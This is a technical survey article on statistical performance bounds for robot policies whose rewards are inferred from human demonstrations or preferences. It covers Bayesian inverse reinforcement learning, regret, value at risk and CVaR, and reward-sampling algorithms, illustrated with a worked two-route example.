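# High-confidence performance bounds for policies trained on inferred rewards

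## Judging a policy when its reward had to be inferred

High-confidence performance bounds are statistical guarantees on how badly an agent might be doing at its task. They are hard to obtain when the agent has had to infer its goal from people, by watching them do the task or asking which of two attempts they prefer. Nobody can then measure the agent's performance directly, because the goal is known only as an estimate. The methods for this setting grew out of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007) and took their present form with Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They consider many candidate goals, weight each by its probability, and calculate how far the agent's behaviour would fall short under each one.

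### Policies, returns and features

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task that unfolds in steps. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function that attaches a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted total of the rewards it collects:

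V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), as does much later work. In their driving example, the features include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights w set how much each feature matters. A policy's expected return is then the dot product V(π, R) = w · μ(π), where the feature counts μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. Because the counts depend only on the policy and its environment, and what people want affects only the weights, the counts can be computed once and then used to find the policy's expected return under any candidate reward of this form with a single dot product.

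Suppose a robot has to cross a floor of white and red cells. The Short route crosses two white cells and two red ones, and the Long route crosses eight white cells and no red ones. Each white cell gives a reward of −1 and each red cell gives a reward of −r. The robot has a complete map of the floor and is missing only the value of r. Without discounting, the feature counts (white, red) are (2, 2) for Short and (8, 0) for Long. The weights are (−1, −r), so the returns are −2 − 2r for Short and −8 for Long. Short is better if r is below 3 and worse if r is above 3.

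### Learning the reward from people

A designer might be able to write r down when there are only two kinds of cell, but driving is harder. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well, because it would have to set exact trade-offs between following distance, speed, lane changes and pedestrian safety. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, starts from the same observation that in many domains it is easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to tune parameters until an agent produces it.

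Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes an MDP without a reward, together with observed behaviour, and infers the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. A robot could instead copy the demonstrations by learning which action goes with which state, but *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) argues that such a copy contains nothing about why the person acted that way, so it may fail in new situations and gives no way to measure the failure. Rewards can also be inferred from preferences, where a person picks the better of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions). This is useful when the person can judge the task but cannot perform it well.

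Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. If a policy's feature counts nearly match the expert's, its return will be close to the expert's for any reward weights, because both returns are the same weights times nearly the same counts. Their algorithm uses this fact and may never recover the true reward. The guarantee is relative to the expert, who may be far from optimal, and it depends on an accurate estimate of the expert's feature counts, which according to Brown and Niekum can take a very large number of demonstrations.

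### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the founding paper of the field, already treated ambiguity as the key issue, since any observed policy is optimal under many reward functions. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three sources of this ambiguity. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any observation. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Third, the observed behaviour may contain too little information to tell two quite different rewards apart.

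More data of the same kind may not determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify it. They propose observing the same person under different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to comparisons between trajectories and find that several rewards still fit the data in the limit of infinite comparisons.

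Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues stress that a learner doesn't need the exact reward if every compatible reward leads to the same result. One example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted return, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Shaping therefore shifts the returns of all policies from a given starting state by the same amount, which leaves the gap between any two policies unchanged. Ambiguity is harmful when two rewards are equally consistent with everything the person did but imply different actions for the robot.

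This can easily happen with the two routes. Suppose that in every demonstration the person stepped around a red cell when a white one was right beside it. If the person chooses perfectly, every r above 1 explains this equally well. But Short is the right route if r = 2 and a serious mistake if r = 20.

When several rewards fit the data equally well, an algorithm that returns only one has to choose among them, and the robot then plans as if that choice were known to be correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, class methods that pick an arbitrary compatible reward as "best-case" methods, which work if the pick happens to be right and which experiments have often found over-optimistic in new settings. A single estimate also can't show how wrong the policy could be. A policy that is optimal for the estimated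 reward has zero loss under that reward, however poor the estimate, so computing this loss gives no information about how the policy would do under the true reward.

One response is to report the whole set of rewards that fit the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach and extends it to several demonstrators, none of whom is optimal. Such a set shows which rewards are possible but not how plausible each one is. If we know only that r exceeds 1, Short's return has no lower limit, so a worst-case analysis gives no useful bound on it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that these sets are generally unbounded, so the analyst has to bound them before a worst case exists, and where to set the bounds is far from obvious.

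### A probability for each reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that a typical problem holds too little information to get only one answer. In their illustration an expert's action leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward in any of the three would be a reasonable explanation. They proposed to treat the person's actions as evidence and to apply Bayes' rule to rewards:

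P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

D is the set of observed state–action pairs. The prior P(R) is one's belief about the reward before seeing D, and the likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward R would have taken the actions in D. Their product, scaled to sum to 1, is the reward posterior.

The likelihood calls for a model of how people choose. A model of flawless choice would be brittle, since one slip by the demonstrator would rule out the true reward for good. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks better actions exponentially more often:

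P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on, and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The parameter β describes the person's reliability. Their choices are random at β = 0 and approach the optimum as β grows (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Like most of this literature, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues take β as known. Brown and Niekum write c for the same parameter, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses α.

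The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. It can leave out the environment's transition probabilities because they appear in every term of Bayes' rule and cancel, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes while using the same model as Ramachandran and Amir. Each choice counts separately, so fragments of a demonstration are usable evidence. The formula is more a convenience than a finding about people, and Skalse and Abate (2024) hold in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model of behaviour will be free of error.

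Suppose a person at a fork can cross either one white cell or one red cell, and both branches then lead to the same place. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of choosing white of 0.50 if r = 1, 0.73 if r = 2, 0.993 if r = 6, and almost 1 if r = 20. Seeing the person choose white therefore raises the odds of r = 2 against r = 1 by nearly half, but barely changes the odds of r = 20 against r = 6. Even ten such choices in a row would raise those odds by only about 7%. Once red is bad enough to avoid, avoiding it is poor evidence of how bad it is, which we need to know to judge a robot that might cross red.

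So the prior has a large influence in the region that matters most for safety. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing else is known about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states should have negligible reward, and a Beta prior when a few goal states should stand out. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior and leave the alternatives to later work. However, Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over a box of reward functions is not neutral, because it makes some policies more likely than others before any demonstrations are seen.

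For the robot, suppose that a prior under which severe costs are rare, combined with a handful of demonstrations, leaves four possible values of r:

| Cost of a red cell (r) | Posterior probability | Return of Short | Return of Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −4 | −8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −6 | −8 |
| 6 | 0.10 | −14 | −8 |
| 20 | 0.05 | −42 | −8 |

The most probable single value is r = 1, under which Short loses half as much reward as Long. Short still has the better mean return over the whole posterior, but the difference is smaller, at −7.4 against −8 for Long. Short is better on average even though there is a 5% chance that it is disastrous.

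Planning for the posterior mean of the reward is a reasonable rule, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for that mean also has the smallest expected loss. This holds because, for a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward, so the average of the returns equals the return under the average reward. The table shows this, since the mean of r is 2.7 and −2 − 2 × 2.7 = −7.4. But the theorem covers only expected loss. A policy with the best average can still do terribly in one case in twenty, and Bajgar and colleagues argue that good average performance is not enough in domains such as driving and robotics, where errors have serious consequences.

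### The problem as Brown and Niekum posed it

Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using the robot, the hospital would want a high-confidence bound on how much worse the robot's policy is than the best policy under the expert's own reward. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations until this loss is, with high confidence, within an acceptable margin.

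They define the policy loss, or regret, of an evaluation policy π under the demonstrator's true reward R* as

loss(π, R*) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, R*) − V(π, R*)

The task is to find a high-confidence upper bound on this loss, given an MDP without its reward, a set of demonstrations and an evaluation policy. The evaluation policy may come from any source, such as hand-tuning or training on another task, though the natural case is a policy learned from the demonstrations. The loss compares it with the best possible policy, not with what the demonstrator did, so a clumsy demonstrator does not lower the standard. Brown's dissertation distinguishes this problem from the older, related one of estimating a new policy's return from data that another policy produced in reinforcement learning. In the older problem, the data contain samples of the true reward and the other policy is usually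 known, but here the learner has neither.

Since R* is unknown, Brown and Niekum use the posterior over rewards instead. The evaluation policy has some loss under each reward, and weighting these losses by the rewards' posterior probabilities gives a distribution over losses. They bound a high quantile of this distribution, called the value at risk.

Rescaling a reward changes no decision, but it does change the policy loss. Doubling all the weights doubles the loss, so unless the scale is fixed, a positive loss could be any positive number. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, while the route example fixes it by setting the penalty for a white cell at 1. Under Brown and Niekum's rule, Short would return −2 for each of the four rewards, and its shortfall against Long at r = 20 would shrink from 34 to about 1.6. A bound on policy loss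 is therefore hard to interpret until someone has decided what a unit of reward is worth, which can't be determined from the demonstrations.

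## Choosing what the guarantee should say

Before computing a bound, the analyst has to decide what it should be a bound on. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, leave this choice open. Their method, Bayesian REX, infers rewards from a person's preferences between demonstrations, and they state the problem in a general form. Given an evaluation policy π, demonstrations D and any performance statistic g, the task is to find a lower bound ĝ for which

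Pr( g(π, R*) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here R* is the demonstrator's true reward and δ is the tolerated probability that the bound is wrong. To bound a loss from above, one can take g to be the negative of the loss.

### Return, regret or margin

Brown, Coleman and colleagues take g to be the expected return. This is cheap to compute, since a policy's feature counts give its return under every candidate reward, while regret also requires the best policy for each one. But a return is hard to judge on its own. If r = 20, Long's return of −8 is the best the robot can do, whereas if r = 1 the same −8 is twice the necessary cost. Regret separates the two cases:

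| Cost of a red cell (r) | Posterior probability | Regret of Short | Regret of Long | Return of Short minus return of Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 34 | 0 | −34 |

The last column gives Short's margin over a baseline. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest such a comparison for robots that already have a default policy, or one known to be safe but suboptimal. If Long is the baseline, Short is better with probability 0.85. The guaranteed margin depends on δ. At δ = 0.15, Short gains at least 2. At δ = 0.05, it loses at most 6, and for any smaller δ, the guarantee is only that it loses at most 34.

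The demonstrator can also be the baseline, which is a less demanding standard than the best policy if the demonstrator is clumsy.

The choice of baseline affects which policy looks risky, since the baseline's own margin is zero under every reward. A worst-case comparison favours Long if Long is the baseline, because Short might lose 34, but favours Short if Short is the baseline, because Long might lose 4. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats the reward a designer wrote down as evidence about the intended one, describes the general problem. Shifting all features by a constant doesn't change which trajectory has the highest expected reward, but it can change a risk-averse choice. If the shift sets one action's features to zero, the agent takes that action unless the alternative is better under every reward in the posterior. The paper considers three reference points: the initial state,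 the feature counts from training, and the expected reward of other trajectories.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, show how much the choice of guarantee matters in a grid of white and red cells whose rewards are both unknown. A single demonstration stays on white cells and leaves part of the grid unvisited. From the same 2,000 sampled rewards, they compute the most cautious policy for return and the most cautious one for the margin over the demonstrator. The first takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may be bad too and a long detour would cross many of them. The second avoids red cells entirely, as the demonstrator did, because it would fall furthest behind the demonstrator if it entered red cells and they turned out to be very bad.

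### Putting the rewards on one scale

Regrets under different rewards can be compared only if the rewards share a unit. The previous section fixed the unit by setting the cost of a white cell at 1 or by making the absolute weights sum to 1. Brown, Coleman and colleagues instead make the squared weights sum to 1.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a threshold in raw reward units is uninterpretable, and they divide the regret by that of a policy that acts at random:

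normalised regret = ( V* − V(π) ) / ( V* − V(random) )

All returns in this formula are under the same reward, and V* is the return of the best policy. The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a policy that does no better than random. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to every return does not change the result.

Applying these rules to the four rewards, with their probabilities unchanged, gives very different results:

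| How the scale is fixed | Largest regret of Short | Largest regret of Long |
|---|---|---|
| A white cell costs 1 | 34 | 4 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Squared weights sum to 1 | 1.70 | 2.83 |
| Regret divided by that of a random policy | 2 | 2 |

Short is by far the more dangerous route on the first scale but the safer one on the next two. Making the absolute weights sum to 1 divides the reward with r = 20 by 21, but the reward with r = 1 by only 2. A very high penalty for red then appears mostly as a very low penalty for white, which makes Short's worst outcome less severe.

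In the last row, the random policy takes each of the two routes with equal probability, so its return is halfway between theirs and every wrong choice has a normalised regret of 2, whether it loses 2 or 34. The difference disappears completely only because there are just two routes, but a random policy will usually also do badly when some states are catastrophic, which enlarges the denominator and makes the loss look smaller.

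A unit that has the same value under every candidate reward is therefore better, if one exists. If a white cell stands for a second of the robot's time, and a second is worth the same whatever the penalty for red, the first row is the right one.

Trinh and colleagues also define percentage improvement over a baseline as the gain in return divided by the baseline's return. This works as intended only when the baseline's return is positive. In the route example all returns are negative, so if r = 1, Short's gain of 4 over Long comes out as −50%. Adding a constant to all returns can make the baseline's return positive, but it also changes the percentage.

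### From a distribution to a single number

Once the quantity and its scale are fixed, the posterior gives a whole distribution of values, and the guarantee has to summarise it. The mean weights every candidate reward by its probability, and the maximum uses only the worst one. The value at risk (VaR) lies between these extremes. For a loss Z and a risk level α, it is the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least α:

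VaR_α(Z) = min{ z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), Brown and Niekum chose VaR because it is much more conservative than the mean but less sensitive than the maximum to extreme rewards that may not match the demonstrations.

They illustrate the problem with the maximum by deriving a worst-case bound from feature counts. If the demonstrator is optimal and the absolute weights sum to 1, the regret can't exceed the largest difference between the demonstrator's and the robot's feature counts. Suppose the demonstrator takes Long, with counts (8, 0), and the robot takes Short, with counts (2, 2). The bound is then 6, while the largest regret in the posterior is 1.62 on the same scale. But the regret reaches 6 only if white cells give a reward of +1 and red cells give nothing, which would mean the demonstrator chose Long because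 it crosses more white cells.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. One formula for it covers both continuous and discrete distributions:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over σ of { σ + E[ max(Z − σ, 0) ] / (1 − α) }

The summaries of regret in the route example, with α = 0.95, are as follows:

| Summary of regret | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3 | 2.9 |
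| VaR | 6 | 4 |
| CVaR | 34 | 4 |
| Maximum | 34 | 4 |

Short's regret is at most 6 with probability 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.95, so its VaR is 6. The worst 5% consists entirely of r = 20, so its CVaR is 34. Setting σ = 6 in the general formula gives the same result, 6 + 0.05 × 28 / 0.05 = 34. The familiar definition of CVaR, the average of all losses at or beyond the VaR, is correct only for continuous distributions. Here it would give 15.3, because regrets of 6 or more make up 15% of the posterior instead of 5%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik use the general formula because Bayesian IRL usually produces a discrete set of sampled rewards.

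VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the last row of the posterior had r = 2,000, Short's VaR would still be 6. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) shows that VaR can also jump as the risk level changes when losses are discrete, whereas CVaR always changes continuously. For example, Short's VaR is 6 at α = 0.95 and 34 at any higher α. Further evidence can also cause a jump. If the person at the fork from the previous section chooses the white cell once more, the probability of r = 20 rises from 5% to about 8%, and Short's VaR at α = 0.95 rises from 6 to 34, which was already its CVaR.

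Another fault of VaR is that the VaR of a total loss can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose a robot has two independent tasks, each with a 4% chance of a loss of 10. At α = 0.95 the VaR of each task is 0, but the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so the VaR of the total is 10. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this can't happen with expected shortfall, which they show to be the same quantity as CVaR. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, moved its market-risk rules from VaR to expected shortfall to capture tail risk.

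Some methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean instead. In a grid experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that plans for the mean reward cuts through a tile of unknown reward because the shortcut is worth 8.0 and turning away is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the shortcut's value to 2.7, and the agent goes around. This method is simple, but the standard deviation also grows when a reward might be surprisingly good, so the agent may wrongly avoid a tile because of that possibility.

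For a robot that could cause serious harm, CVaR of regret is usually the better summary, provided the scale is meaningful. However, it depends heavily on the least probable rewards, about which the demonstrations often provide the least evidence.

### Two meanings of 95%

A 95% guarantee can be a statement about the reward or about the procedure. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, distinguish the two by what is random. In a Bayesian credible interval, the data are fixed and the unknown parameter is random, with the posterior as its distribution. In a frequentist confidence interval, the parameter is fixed and the data are random, and the interval must contain the parameter in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever its true value.

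In reward learning, a Bayesian guarantee means that, given these demonstrations, the bound holds for 95% of the posterior. A frequentist guarantee means that, whatever the true reward is, at least 95% of the demonstration sets that a person with that reward might give would lead to a correct bound. The general problem statement at the start of this section fits either reading because it doesn't specify whether R* or D is random. But Brown, Coleman and colleagues compute ĝ as the δ-quantile of the posterior over g, which gives only the Bayesian guarantee. Trinh and colleagues make this explicit by writing their condition as a probability given D.

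Suppose that the probabilities in the regret table are the prior, and that the demonstrations reveal nothing about r. The posterior then always equals the prior, and the 95% bound on Short's regret is always 6. This bound is always wrong when r is 20 and always correct otherwise. Since r is 20 with prior probability 5%, the bound is correct in exactly 95% of cases averaged over the prior. If a company sold this robot to many households whose values of r followed the prior, the bound would fail for the 5% of households where crossing red does the most damage.

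The example is an instance of a general theorem. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove that Bayesian limits are correct at the stated rate on average over the prior. They note that for some parameter values, a 95% credible interval can still have zero coverage, meaning it never contains the true value. However, in the simplest version of the problem they study, which is setting an upper limit on the rate of a physical process with a flat prior and no background events, the 90% Bayesian limit is correct at least 90% of the time for every true rate, though this required a separate proof.

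The two meanings can converge as the sample grows. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites Hartigan's 1966 result that, for a single unknown parameter, the gap between a credible interval's stated and actual coverage shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Haußmann and colleagues describe a related theorem that requires a correct model and regularity conditions, and they warn that discrepancies may persist in finite samples, particularly with an informative prior. Reward learning often doesn't meet these conditions. More demonstrations don't help if the person never faces a choice that depends on r, and even at the fork, it takes a very large number of choices to distinguish r = 6 from r = 20.

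Bongole and Zamani (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, start from the stronger guarantee. For agents that learn over repeated episodes, they take a high-probability regret bound that holds for every MDP in a class and derive from it a bound on the CVaR of regret that holds under any prior on that class. The reverse inference fails because a guarantee that is correct on average under one prior may not hold for each MDP.

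If a bound has no proof, simulation can check it, as long as the true value stays fixed while the data vary. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes such a check for a different estimation problem. In 1,000 simulated datasets, each with its own true value, about 5% of the 95% intervals missed, which confirmed only the average failure rate across true values. The paper then took 20 of the missed values and generated 1,000 new datasets for each. The intervals failed between 37 and 54 times per thousand, so the earlier misses were due to chance, not a weakness at those values. The equivalent test for a robot would fix one reward, such as r = 20, generate many sets of demonstrations from it and count how often the bound fails.

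### Risk level and confidence in the estimate

Brown and Niekum attach two percentages to their bound. The risk level α sets which quantile of the regret they bound, and they note that values of 0.9 or more are common. The confidence 1 − δ, typically 0.95, accounts for the error in estimating that quantile from a limited number of sampled rewards. With α = 0.90 and δ = 0.05, they are 95% confident that the bound is at least as large as the regret under 90% of the posterior.

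The notation varies between papers. In Bayesian REX, δ is the risk level, and the 95% bound is the fifth percentile of the sampled returns, with no separate allowance for sampling error. Trinh and colleagues call α the confidence, and separately fix the confidence in their quantile estimate at 95%.

In the route example the posterior is known exactly, so δ isn't needed. But if the robot had only 20 rewards drawn at random from that posterior, there would be a 36% chance that none of them had r = 20, and Short's regret would then seem to be at most 6. Drawing more rewards makes this mistake less likely, but it doesn't change the 5% of the posterior that a VaR at α = 0.95 leaves out.

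## Sampling rewards that fit the demonstrations

The route example has four candidate rewards, so its posterior fits in a small table. A reward with even ten weights has too many possible values to list, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each only up to a constant that is usually impossible to calculate. Analysts therefore draw a sample of rewards from the posterior, or replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. The methods differ by many orders of magnitude in how much computation they need. They also differ in how well they reproduce the tail, meaning the few per cent of rewards under which the policy does worst, and VaR and CVaR depend almost entirely on that tail.

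### A random walk over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that wander at random among the candidates and, in the long run, spend time at each one in proportion to its probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from some reward R and repeats four steps:

1. Propose a reward R′ close to R.
2. Find the optimal policy for R′ and its action values Q*.
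3. Multiply the likelihood of the demonstrations, which depends on Q*, by the prior probability of R′.
4. Move to R′ with probability min{1, P(D | R′)P(R′) / [P(D | R)P(R)]}. Otherwise stay at R and count it again.

The constant that nobody can calculate appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels.

Suppose the four probabilities in the route example are the prior, and the robot then sees the person take Short. Let β = 0.5. If r = 2, Short returns 2 more than Long, so the person takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If r = 6, Short returns 6 less and the probability is 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047. A walk that is at r = 2 and proposes r = 6 therefore accepts the move with probability

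(0.10 / 0.25) × (0.047 / 0.731) ≈ 0.026

The walk always accepts the opposite move. In the long run, r = 6 makes up about 0.7% of the sample, down from 10% in the prior, and r = 20 almost never appears. Provided the person is as reliable as β = 0.5 assumes, a single crossing is strong evidence that red isn't very bad, whereas avoiding red gave little evidence of how bad it is.

For their bound, Brown and Niekum modified PolicyWalk so that every proposal stays on the surface where the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. On this surface, r = 2 corresponds to the weights (−1/3, −2/3) and r = 20 to (−1/21, −20/21). A uniform prior on this surface is no more neutral than one over a box of rewards, and it directly affects the tail. Along the edge where both weights are negative, the probability that r exceeds x is 1/(1 + x), which is 1/7 for x = 6 and 1/21 for x = 20. An analyst who chooses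 the uniform prior for lack of a better one therefore assigns nearly 5% probability to penalties above 20, and demonstrations that only avoid red will hardly reduce it.

Most of the computing time goes into the second step. PolicyWalk saves some of it by reusing the current optimal policy. If no action beats that policy under R′, the policy is still optimal and the algorithm doesn't need to plan again. Otherwise, a few rounds of policy iteration, a standard planning method that alternately evaluates and improves a policy, are usually enough. This works on a small map with known transition probabilities. In an Atari game, the agent has to learn a new policy by trial and error for each proposed reward. Brown and colleagues, in their work on Bayesian REX, put the time for one sample at more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, and at that rate 100,000 samples would take over a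 century.

The walk also has to be long, because consecutive rewards resemble each other. Small steps barely change the reward, and large steps mostly lead to improbable rewards that the algorithm rejects. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, where N is the number of states. Their proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. This changes the model of the person, although they consider it harmless because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The likelihood depends on β times the reward, so smaller rewards with the same β describe a person who chooses almost at random. If the analyst raises β to compensate, N enters the exponent of the bound and the guarantee is lost. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement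 Learning*, add that the theorem doesn't cover infinite state spaces.

The estimated tail is accurate if the walk is long enough, but it can be badly wrong after a short walk. In the original posterior for the routes, r = 20 has a probability of 5%. If a thousand correlated steps give only as much information as 50 independent draws, the standard error of that estimated 5% is about 3 percentage points. If r = 20 makes up 2% of the sample, Short's CVaR at α = 0.95 comes out as 17 instead of 34. If it makes up 8%, the CVaR is still 34. Sampling error can therefore make this policy look safer than it is, but not more dangerous. Ramachandran and Amir also note that these posteriors typically have several separate peaks. A walk that takes small steps can spend its whole run around one peak, and the others can't be detected from the resulting sample.

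### Comparing demonstrations instead of planning

Bayesian REX removes planning from the loop by using different evidence. The person provides, or someone else collects, a set of trajectories that may all be poor, together with judgements about which of two is better. The probability of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i is

P(j preferred to i | w) = exp(β w · Φⱼ) / [ exp(β w · Φᵢ) + exp(β w · Φⱼ) ]

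where Φ is the sum of the features over a trajectory's states. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the judgements, and it doesn't involve the best policy for w. If the person says that Short is better than Long, the formula gives the same 0.731 and 0.047 as before, because those were the only two options. But the calculation now uses nothing except the counts (2, 2) and (8, 0). The robot doesn't have to know whether a third route exists.

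An Atari screen has no ready-made features such as "white cell", so Brown and colleagues first train a neural network to condense four consecutive frames into 64 numbers. They use five training tasks so that the network keeps different kinds of information: inferring which action links two successive observations, predicting what an action leads to, estimating how far apart in time two observations are, reconstructing the image, and ranking the demonstrations. They then freeze all but the last layer, which makes the reward a weighted sum of 64 fixed features. The random walk changes only the weights and rescales them after each proposal so that their squares sum to 1.

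Because the features no longer change, the network needs to process each demonstration only once, and the program can store the sums Φ. With m demonstrations of length T, N sampled rewards, k features and |R| computation for one pass through the network, the total computation falls from O(mTN|R|) to O(mT|R| + mkN). For 12 demonstrations of 1,000 observations each and 100,000 samples, this replaces 1.2 billion passes through the network with 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications. In the Atari experiments, comparing each of 12 demonstrations with every other gave 66 preferences, and a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes without using its graphics processor. With the standard settings, the sampler runs for 200,000 steps and discards the first 5,000. Because the samples are still correlated, it keeps only every twentieth of the rest, which leaves 9,750 rewards.

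On small grids, where planning is cheap, the two methods can compete on accuracy. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random 6 × 6 grids with four features, and measured the average regret of the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward:

| Evidence | Method | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
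| Random trajectories, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Random trajectories | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Optimal demonstrations, ranked above random ones | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

Bayesian IRL is better when the demonstrations are few and nearly optimal, because each demonstrated action is evidence against every alternative in that state, whereas two ranked trajectories provide only one comparison. With about ten or more ranked trajectories, Bayesian REX does as well, even though they came from an agent moving at random. Bayesian IRL learns almost nothing from the same trajectories because it treats random moves as attempts to do well. A version of Bayesian IRL that is also given labels for good and bad trajectories reduced the regret to 0.84 at best with 20 trajectories, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX. These comparisons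 use the mean reward and don't test the tail.

The tail that Bayesian REX samples is too thin because it includes no uncertainty about the features. If the 64 features don't capture some hazard, no sampled reward can penalise it, so the spread of the samples won't reflect that risk. The choice of features also affects how well the agent performs. When Brown and colleagues left the ranking task out of pretraining, the agent scored 0 in the racing game Enduro, compared with about 470 when they trained the features on ranking alone.

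Brown and colleagues' prior for the Atari games also affects the tail. It gives zero probability to any weights under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return, because reinforcement learning works better with the rewards that remain. They describe this as only shifting the range of returns. A shift may be harmless for comparing policies, but a lower bound on the return itself depends on the pessimistic rewards that this prior excludes.

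### From action values back to rewards

People don't always have a ranked set of trajectories to offer. For ordinary demonstrations, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning by running the calculation backwards. Getting from a reward to the optimal action values is slow, but getting from the action values to the reward takes one subtraction:

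R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Without discounting, if an action is worth −4 in total and the best that can follow it is worth −2, the reward for the action itself is −2.

ValueWalk, an algorithm by Bajgar and colleagues, proposes a full set of action values and derives the reward from it. The derived reward determines the prior probability, and the action values give the likelihood directly. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, though leaving it out made little difference in practice. They prove that the resulting rewards follow the correct posterior. Because each step of the calculation has a simple derivative, they can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted.

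They measured the time in seconds per effective sample, meaning as many correlated samples as carry the information of one independent draw:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take about four weeks to produce 10,000 effective samples, and ValueWalk would take about two hours. On the smallest grid, the two methods produced matching distributions for all nine rewards, as expected.

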